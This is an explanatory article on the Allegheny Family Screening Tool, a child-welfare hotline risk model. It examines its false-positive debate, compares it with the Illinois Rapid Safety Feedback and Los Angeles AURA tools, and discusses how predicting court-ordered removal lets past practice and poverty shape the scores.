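# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool and the debate over flagging too many children as high risk

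## The hotline decision and what the tool does

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a statistical model that helps child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The hotline serves Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. The county's Department of Human Services ("the county agency") began using the tool in August 2016. For each report, the model uses government records about the people around the child to produce a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest risk). Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it the first automated model of its kind in child protection. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have since introduced similar models, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human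 Services (2024).

Critics say such tools flag many children as high risk who never come to harm, and miss some who do. Whether that criticism is fair to the Allegheny tool depends first on what staff are deciding when they look at a score, and on what would count as a wrong decision.

When someone tells the hotline that a child may be in trouble, the county treats the report as a referral, which can cover several children. The call screener, the employee who takes the report, can recommend screening it in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screening it out, which closes it without an investigation, perhaps with a suggested community service. The screener makes this recommendation without having met the child.

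Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) gives a recent example from Kentucky, where officials dismissed thousands of reports as not meeting the criteria for investigation, and dozens of children with an earlier screened-out report later died or nearly died. Those numbers don't show how many of the dismissals were right. Screening decisions are hard to judge partly because correct dismissals never come to light the way wrong ones eventually do.

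A wrong screen-in usually does less harm than a wrong screen-out, but it affects many more families. An official visits the home, talks to the children's teachers and relatives, and may collect medical records. In the most serious cases, the family can lose the child. On 31 March 2026 a federal judge let a suit by a couple named Hackney proceed over the county's objections, the Pittsburgh television station WPXI reported. The Hackneys' lawyer argues that the county has an unconstitutional policy of ending the family rights of parents with intellectual disabilities. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, links the case to the tool. NCCPR (2026) repeats the lawyers' account that a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The judge decided only that the suit may proceed, and the defendants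 are people, so the court may never rule on the algorithm.

### One referral, from the call to the court

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a school counsellor reports that two young children keep arriving hungry and unwashed, and that their mother may be using drugs. State staff first sort the report by the type of allegation. Because it alleges neglect rather than abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, they classify it as a General Protective Services (GPS) referral and send it to the county. Poor physical care and a caregiver's substance abuse are the two most common allegations in GPS referrals, appearing in about 29 and 22 percent of them in the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

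The call screener then checks the details with the person who reported them and against official records, and adds any household members the counsellor left out, such as the mother's partner. Next, the screener searches the Data Warehouse, the county's linked store of records, which holds each person's history with the child welfare system, along with records from the jail, the courts and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The county expects screeners to review all of this. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

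The screener runs the tool only after the list of household members is complete. The model scores every child on the referral separately, but the screener sees only the highest score, so if one sibling scores 12 and the other 16, the screen shows 16. The score ranks the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses removal as a proxy for harm. For the highest scores, the screen shows a notice instead of the number, and a high-risk protocol marks the referral for investigation unless a supervisor approves screening it out. The model can't score a household whose record is too thin, which left about one referral in ten without a score in April 2017.

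The screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who has the caller's account, the records and the score, and may go against any of them when making the decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that screeners do not learn how their referrals turned out, except in the rare cases when a child dies or nearly dies, so they have had little chance to improve with experience.

If the supervisor screens the referral in, it goes to an investigator in a regional office, who must finish within 60 days of the report. The investigator visits the home, speaks to people who know the family, and decides with a supervisor whether to open a case. An open case means the family needs continuing services or monitoring, some of it voluntary and some not. Removal, usually into foster care, requires a court order, which a judge grants when there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety.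 Removal can happen at any time during the investigation or afterwards. Under the tool's first version, which ran until November 2018, the county opened a case after about 39 percent of the new GPS referrals it investigated, and about 9 percent led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

The county agency says that neither the investigator nor any later caseworker ever sees the score. If so, the score can affect a removal only by changing which families are investigated. Screeners work in a central office and investigators work in the field, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the two groups have little contact. The remark that the Hackneys' lawyers attribute to a caseworker is hard to reconcile with this arrangement. Either someone passed the information on, the caseworker was guessing, or the remark was not made as described. NCCPR treats the account as a reason to put the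 algorithm on trial, but on its own it is an allegation about one conversation.

### Abuse referrals take a different route

If the counsellor had reported bruises and a beating, state staff would have classified the report as a Child Protective Services (CPS) referral. State law requires the county to investigate every CPS referral, so the screener would have had nothing to decide. These referrals call for a faster response and often involve police and doctors. The investigation ends in a formal finding on whether abuse occurred, which can put the perpetrator on ChildLine, the state's registry. A GPS investigation cannot lead to a ChildLine listing, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), which gives neglect, truancy and parental substance use as typical GPS matters.

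The software also calculates a score for CPS referrals, but the score plays no part in whether the county investigates them. Any claim about the tool's effect on hotline decisions therefore concerns GPS referrals. CPS referrals are useful to researchers mainly as a comparison group, since whatever changed for them after 2016 must have had another cause.

GPS referrals can involve serious concerns. About 9 percent include an allegation of physical maltreatment and 2 percent one of sexual abuse or exploitation. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, at least one child left home by court order within three months in 5.4 percent of GPS referrals, over which the county has discretion, and in 5.3 percent of CPS referrals, over which it has none.

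General protective services (GPS) referrals made up about 82 percent of all referrals after the tool's introduction and 79 percent before. In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 referrals in total, or 43 a day, and 11,751 of them were GPS. (The Allegheny County Department of Human Services elsewhere reports more than 80 intake decisions a day, which may count something other than whole referrals.) As of April 2019 the county had 23 screener positions, with 4 people on duty on a weekend evening and up to 15 on a weekday afternoon.

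Rittenhouse and colleagues count 79,725 GPS referrals between January 2010 and September 2019, excluding families who already had an open case and a few smaller groups. Staff screened in 44.4 percent of them. Half of the referrals involved at least one Black child, in a county where 13.5 percent of the population is Black. That imbalance arises before screening, from who reports whom and the conditions families live in, and no screening tool can change it.

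### What screeners did before August 2016

Before the tool was introduced, screeners could look up past foster placements or a parent's arrests in the Data Warehouse, and the county expected them to do so. But they had no guidance on how to weigh the records, such as how much an old neglect report should count compared with a recent jail booking, and the county had no way to confirm that they had looked at the records at all. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation.

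The case for the tool rests on what researchers found when they applied a model to past hotline referrals. Staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model scored as highest risk, and had screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. The county agency has quoted versions of these two figures ever since. They should be read with some care, because the model's own scores determine which cases count as high or low risk. A screener who closed a "highest-risk" referral may have learned something from the call that wasn't in any database.

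Still, the risk ranking did track later foster placement. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, only 1 percent of the lowest-risk referrals that staff investigated led to a foster placement within two years, compared with half of the highest-risk children whom staff screened in. The hotline was probably not using its investigators well when staff screened in nearly half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But half of the investigated children with the highest scores did not go into foster care.

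### Who built it

In 2014, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, the county agency invited proposals for using its linked records in decisions. It received 15 and awarded the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, Irene de Haan of the University of Auckland, Marianne Bitler of the University of California, Irvine, and Vaithianathan's colleagues Tim Maloney and Nan Jiang. The team and the agency considered several uses before choosing the hotline.

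The first version cost $1,185,424, including $500,000 for the model and its design and $280,000 to the consulting firm Deloitte for the technology. Most of the rest, $310,000, went to Stanford University to evaluate the tool's effects. The agency set three aims for the tool: to miss fewer children in conditions that could lead to maltreatment, to cut intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and to make screeners use data more consistently. The first two aims conflict at any fixed level of accuracy, because an office that investigates more families will miss fewer children but bother more people who did nothing wrong.

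The tool's designers are also among its main researchers. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, with one co-author, wrote the 2026 study that many of the figures above come from. They disclose in it that the county contracted them to build the tool, that they still work with it, and that both have interests in a data analytics consulting company. The basic counts of referrals and removals come from county records and leave little room for bias, but their conclusions about whether the tool helped deserve a closer look.

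The tool remains in service despite the Hackney suit. At the end of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it as a model that supports call screeners and supervisors.

### Two ways to be wrong

A risk model can make two kinds of error. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a false positive as a high-risk rating for a child whose true risk is low. A false negative is a low-risk rating for a child whose true risk is high.

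Nobody can observe a child's true risk, so researchers have to measure against a recorded event, such as removal within three months of the referral. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that staff screened in 44.4 percent of GPS referrals, and that removal followed in 9.2 percent of those they screened in and 5.4 percent of all GPS referrals. For every 1,000 referrals, these shares give the following counts.

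| Staff decision | A child removed within three months | No removal within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in (444) | 41 | 403 (false positives) |
| Screened out (556) | 13 (false negatives) | 543 |

The 403 families are 91 percent of those the county investigated, 40 percent of all referrals, and 43 percent of the referrals that did not lead to a removal. The 13 missed cases are about 2 percent of the referrals that staff closed and about a quarter of all removals. A critic and a defender of the hotline could both quote this table accurately and give opposite impressions, so an error rate means little without a stated outcome and denominator.

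Some of the 403 investigations were also useful. The county opens a case after well over a third of its GPS investigations, so investigators saw a need for continuing help in many of these families. Early help may even be why a child stayed at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also count false positives as investigations that end with no substantiated allegation, meaning none that the investigator found to be supported. The 13 is an undercount, because it includes only children whose trouble came to official notice within three months. A child who suffered at home without being reported again is counted among the 543. Some removals are also mistakes, a possibility that Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge.

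The table also counts the staff's errors, which are separate from the tool's, over a period that began more than six years before the tool was introduced. A high score for a family that turns out to be fine is a false positive of the model, but the family is not investigated if the supervisor screens out the referral. A low score for a child in danger does no harm if the screener hears something alarming on the phone and acts on it. The charge of flagging too many children could refer to the scores or to the investigations, and evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

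The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concedes that any system will investigate some of the "wrong" children and so stigmatise them. Following the two ethicists who reviewed the tool before its launch, it argues that the tool should be judged by whether it does at least as well as the staff did without it. That test is reasonable for a county choosing between two ways of running a hotline, but it does not address a different complaint, that a high score is a stronger claim about a family than the evidence justifies.

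## Where the charge of over-classification comes from

The best evidence that a score can overstate a family's risk comes from Illinois. In 2016 and 2017, caseworkers there received alerts giving thousands of children a 90 percent or greater chance of death or serious injury, but they received none for two toddlers whose deaths made the news. In a 2014 test of another tool in Los Angeles, about 95 percent of the alarms were false. Critics have since cited both results against Allegheny's tool. Different people built that tool, for a different decision and with a different kind of scale.

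### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida, after nine children died there between 2009 and 2012. Eckerd Connects, a nonprofit that provided child welfare services in the county, reviewed the nine deaths and all 1,500 open cases for lapses in casework. Lindert (2016) told Congress that Eckerd then brought in a for-profit firm, Mindshare Technology, to pick out the incoming cases most like the earlier deaths, so that those could be reviewed first. The Chronicle of Social Change, a child welfare news site, reported no child deaths in Hillsborough between the tool's launch in 2013 and mid-2015. It also warned against crediting the tool alone, since the county had added many investigators in 2014.

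Illinois DCFS, the state's child welfare department, began using the system in May 2016 to find the children at highest risk of death or serious physical injury among those it had already investigated, and to review the investigations that looked worst. The software scored each child's risk over the following two years from 1 to 100, and the alerts presented that score as a probability.

In December 2017 the Chicago Tribune reporters David Jackson and Gary Marx published the contents of the Illinois alerts. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* reports that they found the software had given 4,100 children a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury and 369 a 100 percent chance. The advocacy group THSC adds that the 369 were all under nine. The software had not flagged Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle, both under two, who died after several allegations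 of abuse. Beverly Walker, the department's director, said the analytics "didn't seem to be predicting much" and ended the $366,000 program, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The state's records were partly to blame. The Tribune found data-entry errors in both toddlers' cases, and neither file linked to the investigations of siblings or of other adults in the home. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that Illinois rules also required the department to erase reports that investigators had judged "unfounded", and that the alerts went to front-line caseworkers with no training in the system. A previous director had awarded the contract without competitive bidding, then resigned amid a controversy over contracts for former associates.

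Eckerd Connects replied that accurate data would have produced different results. Gaps in the files could well explain why two children with troubled histories scored low, but they do much less to explain why 369 children were scored as certain to be harmed. Eckerd also pointed out that the 4,100 were under 3 percent of more than 150,000 cases over two years, and the 369 under a quarter of one percent. An agency could reasonably give 3 percent of its cases a second look, but the complaint was equally about the number attached to each child. Eckerd said the scores showed how closely a child matched past cases, and admitted that the wording on the state's portal was confusing.

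### Los Angeles and Project AURA

The 95 percent figure predates both the Illinois scandal and Allegheny's tool. Los Angeles County's child welfare department had hired SAS, a software firm, to find out whether records could identify the children in most danger, in a project called AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment). SAS took the deaths, near-deaths and "critical incidents" of 2011 and 2012, looked back six months for reports on the same families, and built a score from 1 to 1,000 using earlier referrals, police contacts, and mental health and drug treatment records. It then scored the 2013 referrals and compared the scores with what had happened.

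With the alarm set at 900, the tool would have flagged about 11 referrals a day, or roughly 4,000 over the year. (A radio report, KPCC's *Can an algorithm predict child abuse*, gives the threshold as 800.) A severe event followed within six months in 171 of them, which was 76 percent of all such events, and no severe event followed in the other 3,829. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, reported the same two counts to the county supervisors. By these counts, 95.7 percent of the flags were false alarms, and his memo, Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, is the usual source for that figure. Nash described the 3,829 as children "not at risk for a negative outcome", but the test showed only that no severe event had appeared in the records within six months.

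In the test, the flags caught 76 percent of severe events, and about 4 percent of the flagged referrals had such an event. According to KPCC, a county official said the algorithm was accurate 76 percent of the time for the children it scored highest, which misstates what the 76 percent measures.

NCCPR's *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017) mislabels the result as a "95 percent false positive rate". The 95 percent is a share of flagged cases, whereas a false positive rate in statistics is the share of all cases without the outcome that were flagged. Marie Cohen, a former child welfare social worker who championed AURA, wrote that it flagged the top tenth of referrals for families with an earlier report. That implies about 40,000 referrals, of which about 225 had a severe event. AURA would therefore have flagged 3,829 of some 39,775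 referrals without one, a false positive rate just under 10 percent.

A perfect tool would barely have improved on the 95.7 percent. With only 225 severe events to find, any system that flags 4,000 referrals must raise at least 3,775 false alarms, or 94 percent of the total. The figure mostly reflects how rare the outcome was and how many referrals SAS chose to flag. It says little about how well the model sorted them. Cohen's 2016 columns in The Chronicle of Social Change gave results for narrower and wider cut-offs as well, which show what SAS was trading:

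| Referrals flagged | Share of severe events caught | Share of flags with no severe event in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 57 percent | about 70 percent |
| Top 10 percent | 76 percent | about 96 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 83 percent | about 98 percent (from the counts above) |

Flagging the top 10 percent instead of the top 1 percent would have caught 19 more of every 100 severe events but produced roughly 3,500 more false alarms a year.

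Cohen defended AURA mainly by arguing that the county had the wrong idea of an error. In *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, published in The Chronicle of Social Change, she objected to calling a child who suffers abuse and survives it a "false positive". She compared a high score to a genetic marker for cancer, which calls for monitoring but is not a diagnosis. She thought extra attention did families no harm and probably a lot of good, but that no agency should remove a child because of a score alone.

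No one knows how many of the 3,829 children suffered lesser abuse, so her first point only makes the number less certain. Her second point depends entirely on what happens after a child is flagged. NCCPR argues that no limit on the use of a score will last, because once a child dies and it emerges that the agency had a high score on file, caseworkers will start removing every child with a high score. This prediction is plausible, but AURA provides no evidence either way because the county never used it on a live case. Nash reported in May 2017 that the department had stopped pursuing the project. He objected that so many false positives could overwhelm the system and that SAS kept the model's workings secret.

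Los Angeles now uses a different model, whose designers include two of the people behind Allegheny's tool. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, report that 56.9 percent of the children in its top tenth entered foster care within 24 months, against 8 percent of other investigated children. About 43 percent of those flags were therefore false, compared with 96 percent for AURA. Most of the difference arises because the new model predicts a more common outcome. Foster care follows roughly 13 percent of the investigations in those figures, while AURA's severe events followed about half of one percent of referrals. AURA's top tenth did capture a larger share of its target events, with 76 percent of the severe events against 40.8 percent of the placements for the newer model.

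The new model's flag leads to closer supervision of an investigation already under way. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report 23 percent fewer deaths and near-deaths after flagged investigations in the pilot offices than after similar ones elsewhere. That gives Cohen's argument some support, though the evaluation comes from the model's own designers and compares different offices.

### Three tools and two kinds of number

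| | Rapid Safety Feedback (Illinois) | AURA (Los Angeles) | Allegheny Family Screening Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a score | Children named in an abuse allegation | Children in hotline referrals | Every child on a referral |
| When | After the allegation, alongside the investigation | At the start of an investigation, as planned; in practice only on past referrals | Before staff decide whether to investigate |
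| Outcome | Death or serious injury within two years | Death, near-death or critical incident within six months | Court-ordered removal within two years, if the county investigates |
| How the number appears | 1 to 100, worded as a probability | 1 to 1,000, with no stated probability | 1 to 20, the household's highest score only; a notice replaces the number at the top |
| What a flag triggers | An alert to caseworkers and a review | "Special treatment", in a plan the county dropped | For GPS referrals, an investigation unless a supervisor approves screening out |

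Illinois differs from the other two in the fourth row. A model that states probabilities is calibrated if about 90 in every 100 children it puts at 90 percent go on to suffer the outcome, and likewise for other probabilities. If the Illinois alerts were calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would die or suffer serious injury within two years. AURA's test found about 225 severe events in the six months after a year's referrals in Los Angeles, which has one of the largest child welfare systems in the world. The periods and definitions differ, but not enough to make thousands of such cases in Illinois believable.

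Stating the risk as 100 percent is even worse, because one unharmed child among the 369 is enough to disprove it. It also implies that caseworkers can't help, which is strange in an alert meant to prompt them to protect children.

Eckerd explained that the scores measured resemblance, which suggests how such numbers might arise. Its formula is secret, so this illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 reported children suffer severe harm, and that 95 of those 100 fit the pattern of a baby with an earlier report and a parent with a drug record. Suppose also that 10,000 of the 100,000 fit it. A child who fits the pattern then has a 95 in 10,000 chance of severe harm, or just under 1 percent. An alert that reported a perfect match as a 100 percent chance would overstate the danger about a hundredfold, even if every record were accurate.

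A score of 20 on Allegheny's scale means that a child's estimated chance of removal is among the highest the model gives. It doesn't show how high that chance is, and some children would rank at the top even in a group where hardly anyone comes to harm. A 20 therefore can't be false in the way that a predicted 100 percent chance can. The ranking is wrong if the order is wrong, for instance if children who score 20 enter care no more often than those who score 12. On past referrals, the order was informative, since foster care was far more common at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

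A rank doesn't show the size of the risk. A supervisor who sees a 20 can't tell from the number alone whether the chance of removal is 10 percent or 50 percent, and someone in a hurry may take 20 out of 20 to mean that removal is nearly certain. A calibrated percentage would give the supervisor more information.

### How the charge reached Allegheny

Critics had linked the failures of other tools before Allegheny's had much of a record to examine. Big Data Is Watching (2016), a site opposed to these tools, grouped Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois with AURA and a New Zealand experiment that, by its account, wrongly predicted abuse more than half the time. The New Zealand model is the most closely related to Allegheny's, since Vaithianathan led the work on both. NCCPR (2022) later opened an attack on California's next generation of models with AURA's 95 percent figure. The ACLU of Washington,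 a civil liberties group, cites Illinois as an example of how risk tools in general can harm decisions, and StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children* discusses AURA's thousands of false positives and Allegheny's scores in the same paragraph. Some critics go further and give Allegheny's tool a failure rate of 99.8 percent, which, like AURA's figure, depends on the outcome measured and the denominator used.

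The Associated Press (2022) made the most influential link between Allegheny and Illinois. Its investigation raised questions about the reliability of Allegheny's tool and its effect on racial disparities, and said that "related issues" had ended plans elsewhere, including in Illinois. (Oregon has since dropped its own tool, as PBS reported.) The comparison with Illinois fairly raises a question about reliability, but it is a weak precedent on race because the reasons Illinois gave in 2017 were missed deaths, excessive alerts and bad data.

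The rarity of severe harm does affect Allegheny's tool. If only deaths and grave injuries count as the true outcome, nearly every family the county flags will be a false alarm, and no improvement to the model can change that unless the county flags only a tiny share of referrals. The weakness behind the missed deaths in Illinois also applies in part, because a model built on records can only score what the records contain. Supervisors in the three Los Angeles offices that use the newer model to find low-risk referrals told its designers that families with little history sometimes score low even when the caller's account plainly calls for an investigation. Allegheny's tool gives no score when the record is too thin, and its screeners also see the caller's account. These two safeguards should catch some of these cases.

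The criticism about false certainty does not apply to the Allegheny tool. Its screen has never displayed a 90 or 100 percent chance of anything for a family, and the tool is not presented as predicting death or injury. A criticism in the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) fits it much better. Such models often predict a child's removal, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone mistreated the child.

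## Choosing what to predict

The ACLU points out that a removal doesn't prove mistreatment. The team, hired to protect children, considered other outcomes before training its model on court-ordered removals. It needed an outcome common enough for the model to learn from, and preferably one that the county agency did not itself bring about. Nothing in the county's records met both conditions and was also clearly harm to a child.

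### Deaths are too few, and other harm goes unrecorded

A team builds a model like this by comparing children in past cases who had some outcome with those who did not, and working out which records set the two groups apart. The obvious outcome is death or critical injury from maltreatment, which Pennsylvania calls an Act 33 event. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) explains that these events were too rare to use. For April 2010 to February 2015, the designers found 21 children who had one more than 50 days after a call to the hotline, a gap that ensured the event was a new incident. Staff had screened out 10 of the 21.

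The county cares a great deal about the ten dismissals that preceded a death or a critical injury, but 21 cases are far too few to train a model on. The team had more than 800 variables to choose from. By the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance, roughly 40 of 800 unrelated variables would appear connected to the deaths by chance.

Beatings and hunger are much more common than deaths, but the county knows of them only if someone reports them and someone else records them. The designers rejected the natural record, an investigator's finding of maltreatment, because substantiated maltreatment has no very meaningful definition for GPS referrals. Two of them later counted investigations without a substantiated allegation as false positives, so they evidently think the finding is somewhat informative.

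*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) describes two tools that agencies use during investigations to predict maltreatment rather than removal. Rapid Safety Feedback, the product behind the Illinois alerts, estimates the chance of another maltreatment finding within 12 months and flags every child above 50 percent. The Illinois alerts referred to death or serious injury, which is much rarer. The Severe Harm Predictive Model estimates the chance of physical or sexual abuse within 18 months. Because a finding is an investigator's conclusion, a model that predicts findings depends on the judgment of agency staff at least as much as one that predicts removals.

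Even with better records of harm, the team would need to follow children whom the agency had left alone, because the risk that matters at the hotline is the chance that a child will come to harm if nobody steps in. Builders of hospital readmission models can approximate this by studying patients who had no follow-up care after discharge. In Allegheny's data, staff had investigated about half of the children, and some of those families then received services or had a child removed. If the services worked, the record shows that the child stayed at home, so the model learns to associate that family's history with low risk.

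### Version 1 made two predictions

Version 1 of the tool contained two models, each of which made a prediction conditional on the screening decision. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the referral out. The other estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years if staff screened it in. The designers reasoned that the county could skip investigating families with a low chance of re-referral, and that families with a high chance of removal had the most risk and need.

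| Outcome | Counted among | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New referral within two years | Children on GPS referrals that staff screened out | 53 percent |
| Removal within two years | Children on GPS referrals that staff screened in | 13 percent |
| Death or near-death from maltreatment, at any time | Children on past referrals | About 0.1 percent |

Without the conditions, the model would have learned the hotline's screening patterns. Only 5 percent of the children whom staff screened out entered foster care within two years, compared with the 13 percent in the table. Part of that gap presumably reflects screeners' good judgement in choosing the more troubled families to investigate. Part may arise because the county is much less likely to remove a child from a home that no investigator has visited. A model trained on both groups without accounting for the screening decision would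 mix the two effects.

The removal model learns only from children whom the county investigated but scores everyone, so it probably overstates the danger to children who were screened out. A screener who closed a referral after a reassuring phone call, for example, knew something about the child that is not in the data.

Version 1 showed screeners a single number, the highest score that either the removal model or the re-referral model gave to any child on the referral. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the example of an older child who scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one who scores 7 and 11. The screen would show 15, the older child's re-referral score. That score measures the likelihood of another call, but a busy screener could easily read it as a measure of danger. The flag for the highest-risk referrals, which the county then called a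 "mandatory screen-in", used only the removal score.

### Why the county stopped predicting new calls

Another call to the hotline is weak evidence of harm. Separated parents fighting over custody may report each other every few months, and a neighbour may call repeatedly about one unchanged problem. The re-referral model could accurately predict more calls about a child in either situation and so give the child a high score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives this as a reason for removing the model from version 2.

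There were other reasons not to predict re-referral. Screening staff felt that many referrals with high re-referral scores did not seem to warrant investigation. When the designers compared the scores with medical records of injuries, the re-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores. Black families are also more over-represented among incoming calls than at any later step, and a model that predicts calls carries that imbalance into its scores.

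These are good reasons, but the county gave up re-referral, an outcome it had defended as independent of the agency because the calls come from the community. Version 2 predicts only removal, which cannot happen unless agency staff ask for it.

### What the court adds

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services addresses this objection to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in its published answers to common questions: "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" It replies that a judge decides whether to remove a child from home, and that the parents, the children and the county all have lawyers, so the outcome is "reasonably independent of the County child welfare system". Removal is also the most drastic step the agency can seek, so staff who go to court for it were presumably worried. And because investigators never see the score, a high number can't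 push them towards asking for a removal.

The argument about the court is only half right. Court review should keep some unjustified removals out of the data, because a judge can turn down a removal that the agency wants. But it does nothing about children in danger whom the agency overlooks. A case reaches a judge only after the agency has decided that the child can't safely stay at home, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Trends in Child Welfare Out-of-Home Placement* (2019).

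Hiding the score from investigators is a stronger safeguard, because an investigator who knew a family had scored 20 might look harder for grounds to remove the child. But investigators may still see much of the data behind the score, because the county's child protection staff have access to the Data Warehouse. A mother's old case can therefore raise her score at the hotline and also influence the investigator who visits her.

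The county has not always treated this safeguard as permanent. In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services planned to explore whether managers and supervisors of investigations should have the score, and it listed "reinforcing our own system behavior" among the risks. Giving them the score would have greatly weakened the argument for independence. The department had made no such change by the time of its 2024 research summary.

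### How past practice and poverty enter the target

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who spent a year reporting on the tool, set out the main objection in a 2018 Scientific American article, *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. She argued that the model predicts a decision by the agency and the legal system, not maltreatment itself. She accepted that the designers chose to predict removal out of necessity and without ill intent.

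Because the model predicts removals, it can repeat past caseworkers' mistakes. The designers trained version 2 on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. Suppose that caseworkers in those years were too quick to remove the children of parents with a drug record. The model would then treat a drug record as a stronger sign of danger than it is, even after caseworkers changed their practice. More data from the same years would not correct this, and a standard accuracy test would not reveal it, because the test checks the scores against the same removals.

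Surveillance matters because the agency can remove only the children it knows about. Parents who rely on public clinics leave records in the county's system, while those who pay privately for addiction treatment or hire a nanny in a bad month do not. The tool may therefore miss abuse in professional households, as argued in the Scientific American essay. Erin Dalton, a county official, also told Eubanks (2018), "We definitely oversample the poor." She added that the data could still help protect children, which may well be true, since a biased record can contain useful information.

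The effect of poverty is harder to separate from real danger. Pennsylvania's GPS category includes a lack of adequate housing, according to Pennsylvania Partnerships for Children's *2023 SOCW Source Notes* (2024). A child without a safe place to sleep is badly off whatever the cause, but if a court removes the child partly because the family has no home, the removal counts the same in the model's data as one for a beating, although a rent payment might have solved the problem. Eubanks's complaint that the tool confuses "parenting while poor with poor parenting" is strongest in cases like this.

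*The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU audit of the tool, describes a feedback loop in which the tool helps to determine the removals that people then use to judge its accuracy. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal. The loop can't have affected the training of the first two versions, because the designers followed outcomes for version 2 only until 31 July 2016, just before the tool went into use, and the data for version 1 ended earlier. Any model trained on referrals after that date would be exposed to the loop, as would any test of accuracy on live cases.

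In their account of version 2, the tool's designers call it a valid concern that the model "may be predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying risk of harm. Their main evidence against this is that children with higher scores also went to the local children's hospital with injuries more often.

Dare and Gambrill, the ethicists whom the county commissioned, grant in *Ethical Analysis* (2017) that a family's history with the agency may lead the tool to overstate its risk. They argue that this matters less than it would in policing, because a high score at the hotline leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out how the family is really doing. A tool that sends police to stop young Black men because police have stopped them before leads only to more stops. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed in its *Response to Ethical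 Analysis* (2017), saying that the investigation would help determine whether the family should be referred for services.

Their argument supports using an imperfect score to decide which families to visit, but not which to separate. The contrast with policing is weaker than they suggest. A police stop can lead to an arrest and an investigation can lead to a removal, so in both cases the intervention can produce the event that the model counts. Much therefore depends on whether investigators correct the score's mistakes, which they are better placed to do when they don't know the score.

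### Involvement, removal or harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has described what the score predicts in several ways. On an older web page, the agency wrote that the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare" and, a few lines later, that a higher score means a greater chance of placement outside the home. Its 2024 summary refers to safety issues so serious that a judge will order a removal within two years. On its current page, the agency says that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years".

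Involvement, removal and harm are different events and occur at different rates. About half of the children in the designers' data had a new referral within two years, which could count as involvement, and about 9 percent were removed. Harm has no agreed count, and it doesn't match removal, because many harmed children stay at home and courts remove some children who were not harmed.

The wording of the 2024 summary is the most careful of these, though it still assumes that every removal reflects a grave safety problem. The current wording is the simplest for a parent to understand and the least accurate. It also makes the tool easier to accuse of over-classification, because critics can fairly count every flagged child who was never harmed as an error if the tool is described as predicting harm. If it were described as predicting removal, they would have to count removals instead and argue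 separately that removal is the wrong thing to predict.

### Two families the score would rank the wrong way round

Two invented families show what this means for a screener. In the first, a mother of children aged two and four is addicted to heroin. She has lost her flat and sleeps in a friend's living room. She has been reported before, an older child is already in foster care, and she once spent a few nights in jail for shoplifting. She has never hit anyone. A nurse now reports that the children are dirty and often miss meals, and the state classifies the report as a GPS referral. Suppose that among 100 investigated families with records like hers, a court would remove a child from 45 within two years, and a child would suffer a violent injury in one.

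In the other family, a father beats his eight-year-old son. Both parents have good jobs and private insurance, and the county has little on record about them beyond one old report that came to nothing. A teacher who knows nothing of the beatings reports that the boy is missing a lot of school, which is also a GPS referral. Suppose that among 100 such families, where someone is secretly violent, a court would remove a child from 3 and a child would suffer a violent injury in 20. Removal is rare because the signs are hidden, and because the mother might leave with the boy if the truth came out, so the county would have no reason to go to court.

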